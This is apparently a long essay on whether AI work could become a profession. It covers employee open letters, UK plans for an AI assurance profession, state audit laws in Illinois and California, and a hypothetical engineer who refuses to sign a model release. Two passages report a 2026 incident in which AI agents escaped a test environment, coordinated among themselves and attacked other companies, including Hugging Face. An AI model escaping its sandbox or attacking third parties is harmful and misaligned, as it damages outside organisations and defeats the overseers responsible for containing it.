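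He also writes that staff were held back because few belonged to a union and many had signed agreements not to speak publicly, sometimes even after they left. Protests against work for American immigration agencies had less clear results. In one small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company because they thought a product might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. Respondents may have exaggerated their principles, but leaving a job is at least a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

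Belfield warned that activism might weaken as the supply of trained people grew and newcomers no longer shared the same culture. Later events partly support him. In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles to remove the pledge not to develop weapons. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the military to loosen limits on its use of their AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for the kind of contract Anthropic had refused.

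The most powerful staff action in the AI industry's history was about who should lead a company, not about safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. Many employees held shares whose value depended on the company's future, so they had financial as well as principled reasons to support him. Whether this much staff power makes a company more careful depends on what the staff want.

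### Who moved the laboratories in 2026?

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that slowing down alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

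The list was still growing days later. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on the first day, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, and the software developer Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by early August. A rough count of the three largest groups, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes, compares signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

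| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

More than nine in ten employees had not signed, even at Anthropic. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz notes that the best-known people were much more likely to sign than the average employee. Professional bodies usually find senior practitioners the hardest to influence, yet many of them signed within a day. Signing surely was easier because they weren't agreeing to any restriction on themselves.

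Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore a poor test of whether staff can make a company do something it does not want to do, and Project Maven is a better one. The events of 2026 look more like the campaign by Alberta's accountants, because leading companies already wanted the change and gained from having a wider group ask for it.

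The signatories also wanted different things. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who signed said he did not favour stopping. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter understated the danger. The letter's vagueness is presumably one reason so many people signed, but it also left them without an agreed position on when a slowdown should start.

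The security breach is more likely than the letter to have changed what a company did. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In early June, before both the disclosure and the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

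Outside pressure continued after the summer. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three states' AI safety laws called on the laboratories to coordinate the pace of development until safety research caught up. Eight days later Amodei also called for coordinated pacing. By early December he had published a second essay, on what he thought legislation should include, and OpenAI had agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). These events came so close together that nobody can say how much the employees' letter contributed to any of them.

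Neither Axios nor Nolan mentions a professional society in describing what led to the letter. A society would have been slower, because its committees have to agree on a text, but it could have included people an employees' letter leaves out, such as academics and engineers at the companies that buy AI. It could also have kept working on the problem after the news coverage faded. Employees know more about what their companies are building and can threaten to leave, which no society can do for them. But they risk their jobs and perhaps their shares if they go further than their employer likes, and a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names even though their employers supported the letter.

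### How much do the laboratories need a society?

A conference can review only the work submitted to it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, its training data or the hardware it had used, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some of its more valuable papers for six months. Stanford University researchers score leading AI developers on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

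There is no good estimate of how much frontier research goes unpublished, and the laboratories still publish a good deal, especially on safety. They are most likely to withhold research on making their models more capable, because a rival could copy it. A professional society worried about the pace of AI would most want to see that same research.

Peer review can still improve what a laboratory discloses. In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In response to reviewers' questions, the company added details about how it had trained the model and tested its safety. But DeepSeek had already released R1 to the public in January, so the review could not affect that decision.

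The heads of the laboratories depend on societies even less. Altman left university without a degree and needs no professional credential to run OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is a Nobel laureate and a fellow of the Royal Society. The society could in principle revoke his fellowship, but he would keep his job.

The laboratories need to recruit, and many of the people they want still care about conferences. NeurIPS could, for example, refuse to let a company sponsor the meeting or advertise jobs there unless it published its safety tests. The organisers would lose money if a large sponsor withdrew, and the condition might lead to a dispute under competition law if competing companies had helped to write it. A company could also keep hiring without a stand at the conference, since the best-paid researchers hardly need to visit one to learn about job offers.

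## Could AI work become a profession, and whose work?

AI work includes both a student adapting a small model to sort photographs and an executive approving the release of a model that millions of people will use. Hardly any rule would suit both, yet people who want AI to become a profession often write as if everyone in the field did the same job. Four groups could plausibly become a profession: all AI developers, safety researchers, outside evaluators and auditors, and the few people at each company who approve training runs and releases.

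Established professions usually have an agreed body of knowledge, work that a law or a client can reserve for them, a way to exclude people who do that work badly, and a duty to someone other than their employer.

| Group | Agreed knowledge | Definable task | Way to exclude people | Duty beyond the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI developers | Some, mainly mathematics and programming | No | None | Only in voluntary codes |
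| Safety researchers | Little, as they dispute basic questions | No | Informal, through jobs and grants | A moral one for many, but rarely a formal one |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Still forming | Yes, once a law or contract defines the audit | A Californian register from 2029 | Possible, although the developer usually pays |
| People who approve training runs and releases | Little | Yes | None yet, but easy to design | Mainly to the company |

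Developers as a whole are the weakest candidates for a profession. They work in almost every industry, and anyone with a computer can download a model and change it. American states failed to interest software engineers in a licence, and "AI developer" is an even vaguer job description than "software engineer".

Safety researchers study how to make AI systems reliable and controllable. Of the four groups, they may be the closest to a community with a common purpose, but licensing would probably harm them, and a learned society would suit them better. Their field needs newcomers who question its assumptions, and a licensing board would have to decide which of several rival approaches counted as competent.

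Auditors have a clearer task, and some governments have started to require their services. The people who approve releases are even easier to identify, since there may be only a few dozen of them at the leading companies. They have no common training, but a state can regulate a role before a profession forms around it. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, financial regulators must approve anyone who holds certain top posts at banks, and can ban them from the industry.

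### The case for registration

BCS, the chartered professional body for computing in Britain, wants to register a much larger group. Its *Living with AI and emerging technologies* calls for every technologist in a "high-stakes IT role", especially in AI, to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics and competence. The paper also calls for chief executives without technical training to share accountability. It cites the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran British post offices.

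BCS supports its case with a survey of 1,304 of its members in August 2023. In the survey, 81% thought it important for technologists to demonstrate their ethics through professional standards, and 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. Of those who said how their employer had responded, 41% had received no support. Of the unsupported members, 13% said they had been threatened with dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left.

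That last figure probably represents very few people, about 13 if only those who had faced a challenge answered the question. BCS also has something to gain from registration, because it registers technologists. The survey supports protecting people who raise concerns, which BCS also recommends, more strongly than it supports registering them, because an employer willing to threaten an engineer could threaten a registered one too.

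Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, argues that biomedical researchers have developed strong norms of responsible conduct, partly in response to scandals, while AI research is younger and its norms are much weaker. He wants AI scientists to develop norms of their own. Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt are more cautious. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* quotes their view that such norms can play only a "limited role" and are not sufficient, but that norms practitioners develop themselves could inform other ways of holding people accountable. For example, a court deciding whether a company had been careless could ask what competent practitioners normally do.

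### How AI development differs from medicine

The best-known sceptical argument is in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt gave four reasons why these principles might work less well in AI than in medicine.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and the law and professional codes require doctors to act in the patient's interest. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Their employers, their users and the people their systems affect may want incompatible things, and employees of a private company owe their main duty to the company. Financial auditors have no equivalent of a patient either, but the law gives them duties to investors. A law could do the same for people who audit or approve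 AI models, but it would be much harder to write one for an ordinary developer whose code may end up in thousands of products.

Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and has revised its standards after scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn what harm their decisions caused. But every profession started without a history, and AI developers now have some serious incidents to learn from. They could also borrow from older fields such as cyber security. AI's shorter history is mostly a reason to expect slow progress.

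Hospitals have ethics committees, and doctors have precedents for turning a principle into a decision about a particular patient. AI developers had few proven ways to do this when Mittelstadt wrote, and people who agree that a system should be "fair" may disagree about what fairness requires. Since then, the leading companies have published safety frameworks and begun testing their models for dangerous abilities. People can agree more easily on whether a model can help someone build a weapon than on whether it is fair, but developers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

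A negligent doctor can lose their licence, and patients can sue. Expulsion from ACM or the IEEE does not stop anyone from working. Several American states have passed laws on AI safety, but these mainly penalise companies, so individual AI practitioners are still less accountable than doctors.

Mittelstadt argued that principles are not enough, but he did not oppose professional status. He proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and called it a "regulatory oddity" that society licenses professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. He also warned that professional ethics directs attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies that employ them. This is a serious problem for any scheme that registers engineers but does not constrain the executives who decide when a system launches.

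### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

Britain has the most advanced scheme for creating a new AI profession, which covers the people who check AI systems. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted at least 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people. Customers had no easy way to tell which companies were competent. Some certificates in AI assurance existed, but UKAS, the national accreditation service, had not accredited any of the bodies that issued them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could cause harm.

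The government considered three ways to improve quality:

| Option | What would receive the mark of quality | The government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person | Most promising in the near term, but needs training courses and a clear scope |
| Process certification | A method, such as a test for bias | Slow, costly and hard to update |
| Accreditation | A firm | Too few standards to judge firms against, and services too varied |

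Officials looked at how process certification had worked in cyber security. In a 2021 survey, firms said certifying a product under one international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many had opted out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also tend to combine several methods for each customer, so certifying one method would reveal little about the whole job.

This reasoning has a weak point. The government was reluctant to certify methods partly because experts do not yet agree on the best ones, but certifying people also requires deciding what good work looks like. The best reply is that a well-trained person can change methods as the field develops, while a certificate for a method goes out of date. The roadmap also concedes that it may be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately.

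A standard would have to cover a wide range of skills, according to research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. All auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who assess how a company manages AI need more skill in leadership and strategy, and those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because practical courses are scarce and expensive. The government suggested auditing as a first specialism for certification because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

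In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to begin this work, initially for one year. BCS leads it and sets out five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what practitioners should know and be able to do |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
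| Information access | Requirements for what assurance firms need to see |
| Data standards and international links | Advice on adopting standards and fitting in with other countries' schemes |
| Building the profession | Advice on growth and on future professional status |

The work on information access may matter most, because developers often refuse to show assurance firms their training data or the inner workings of a model, and even an excellent auditor cannot assess what a developer withholds.

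The consortium does not appear to have published any of these deliverables by late September 2026, but it has until about June 2027 to finish. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference that September that it was helping to build the foundations of an "emerging profession".

Several core members could gain from a new profession. BCS offers professional registration, UKAS accredits certifiers, and the British Standards Institution sells standards and certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and two independent experts have less obvious commercial interests. No AI laboratory is a core member, but techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads an industry advisory group.

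Demand for the credential is also uncertain. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), investors are asking for evidence of assurance, insurers consider it when they decide what to cover, and some buyers are writing AI governance into contracts. The software engineering licence never had such demand. But techUK promotes the industry, and a customer who wants an independent check may not care whether the person doing it is registered. The UK Cyber Security Council has had government support for years and still depends heavily on a grant.

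### Compulsory audits in the United States

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that, from January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

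The law passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed it. Finding auditors will be difficult. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

Audits under the Illinois law must follow accepted auditing standards, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, but most of these do not yet exist for AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of whole AI systems and found more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. Most were concepts or proposals, so working auditors may be more consistent than the literature.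 *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also describes a lack of tools, standards and competencies, and notes that European standards bodies are writing some of the missing standards for the EU's AI Act.

California has passed a law regulating AI auditors. From January 2029, no person or firm may offer, sell or carry out an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without joining a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Applicants must pay an annual fee, describe their services and procedures, and list any relevant certifications. They do not have to pass an exam or hold a qualification.

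The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the same work at the company in the past year. Staff may not seek a job with the company while they are auditing it. The final law dropped an earlier version's 12-month ban on joining the company after the audit, so auditors who hope to be hired there soon afterwards still have a reason to be lenient.

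Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Auditing firms are not allowed to punish staff for reporting violations. Licensed accountants can instead meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This gives accountants a head start in the new market. Whether the public also gets better audits depends on how many accountants understand AI.

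The fee could be a problem for small firms. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it.

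At the federal level, six AI companies and President Trump signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company promised to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the firms under audit will help decide what the auditors look for.

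| Scheme | Who qualifies as an auditor | Who pays the auditor | Who can be struck off |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK consortium | Undecided | Usually the customer | Nobody yet |
| California's register | Anyone who registers and follows the rules | Usually the company under audit | Registered people and firms |
| Illinois's audit law | An independent third party | The developer | Apparently nobody, as the law seems to create no register |
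| White House accord | Whoever the company chooses | Presumably the company | Nobody |

Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's register of auditors must open, so developers will choose their first auditors without it. Once the register opens, a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes accreditation standards for auditors and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors. The body would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it. That would make it harder to capture but probably slower to act, because the governments might disagree. The paper also warns that the risk of lawsuits could put people off becoming auditors. Complete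 immunity, however, would give auditors less reason to be careful.

### An engineer who refuses to sign

An outside auditor usually reports on a company's safety measures and leaves the company to decide what to release. A stronger rule would require a named person to approve each release. European and British law already requires this for medicines, where a manufacturer cannot sell a batch until a "Qualified Person", who often works for the manufacturer, has certified it. In Britain, professional bodies for pharmacists, chemists and biologists jointly assess people who want to do this work.

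Suppose a country adopts a similar law for powerful AI models. Priya, a registered engineer, has to sign before her company can release a new one. Tests show that users can sometimes bypass its safeguards and get help with dangerous biology. Her managers think the risk is small and want to launch before a competitor does, but Priya refuses to sign.

The law protects the public better than it protects Priya. The company would commit an offence if it released the model without a signature, so her managers cannot simply overrule her. They can still move her to another job, pass her over for promotion or dismiss her.

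A mandatory register gives an AI practitioner a reason to refuse to sign for a model she believes is unsafe, and her managers may find that reason hard to dismiss. If she signs, she could be struck off and lose the right to do this work anywhere. The argument is much weaker with a voluntary register, since she could leave it and keep her job.

Employment law might help Priya, depending on why she refused to sign. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the state's AI law protects employees who raise safety concerns. Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects people who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Priya would have a strong case if signing meant making a false statement to a regulator, but she might not if she merely disagreed with her managers about the risk.

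Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, objected to continuing work on a medicine that contained saccharin, which some people then suspected of causing cancer. After the company took her off the project, she resigned and sued. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee who refused an order, but Pierce lost because the court saw her objection as a difference of medical opinion. Most arguments about whether an AI model is safe enough would also be differences of opinion, at least until the field has clearer standards, so a professional code might not protect an AI worker who refused an order.

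The company may not need to dismiss Priya. If any registered engineer can sign, it can ask Tom, who is also registered and has always been more relaxed about risk. If nothing requires him to learn why Priya refused, he may sign in good faith. Her refusal would then have delayed the release by a few days, and her managers would go to Tom first next time.

Financial auditing has a partial remedy. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements with the old auditor. The new auditor must try to speak to the old one before taking the job. An AI law could likewise require Priya to record her reasons for refusing, send them to a regulator and show them to the next signatory. Tom could still sign, but he would have to explain why he disagreed, and he would be in far more trouble if the model later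 caused harm. A stricter law would let only an outside signatory reverse a refusal.

Giving one engineer a veto also has drawbacks. If signing could end Priya's career and refusing could not, she might reject models whose benefits clearly outweigh their risks. A right of appeal would reduce this problem, and the regulator could monitor how often signatories refuse.

A more basic weakness in the comparison with medicines is that a Qualified Person checks a batch against a specification a regulator has already approved, and Priya has no such specification. Mittelstadt also points out that no single person may fully understand a complex AI system, so Priya would have to rely on tests other people designed. Until somebody sets a threshold for acceptable risk, her signature would mean only that one well-informed person was willing to take responsibility.

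### If AI systems do the work

Rules for individuals may have less effect as AI systems take over more of the work. According to O'Sullivan, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began communicating with one another in the July 2026 breach that led the company to pause some of its training, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There is no sign that any engineer told them to, so a disciplinary tribunal would have found nobody to punish for the attack itself. It could still have asked who approved the test and why they thought the agents could not get out.

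Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that automation undermines professional credentials more generally. A licence tells the public that a qualified human has exercised judgment, but AI can now produce competent-looking judgment very cheaply. A licensed engineer may sign a report that a model largely wrote, and licensing rules do not explain what the signature then means. Lovén suggests three alternatives:

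- **Narrower credentials** would cover one way of working with AI, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft.
- **Liability credentials** would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, whether or not they were careless.
- **Audits of the workflow** would certify the whole process by which people and AI systems produce the work.

This is an opinion paper with no data on whether any of these measures would work. Strict liability looks least suited to the most dangerous models, because no individual could pay for a catastrophe. Employers would probably promise to cover signatories' losses, removing much of the pressure on them. Auditing the workflow is more promising for AI laboratories, because it would cover the agents as well as the staff.

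All three depend on people who can tell when an AI system is wrong, and such people may become harder to find. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that checking AI output requires expertise that people develop by doing the work themselves. A company that replaces its junior staff with AI saves money immediately but leaves the whole profession with fewer experts later. Lovett presents this as a prediction, not as something already observed across a profession.

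A 2025 study that Lovett cites is some early evidence of the underlying problem. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, which suggests the risk is not limited to trainees.

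Automation affects developers, auditors and the people who approve releases differently. A licence for developers would lose most of its value if AI agents wrote most of the code. Auditors can use AI to examine far more of a system than they could by hand, but their independence is doubtful if the company under audit also built the tool. The people who approve releases would keep their legal responsibility however much of the work AI systems did. But they might understand less of what they were approving, so a law that relied on their signatures would also have to give them the time, staff and independent tests to check the systems.
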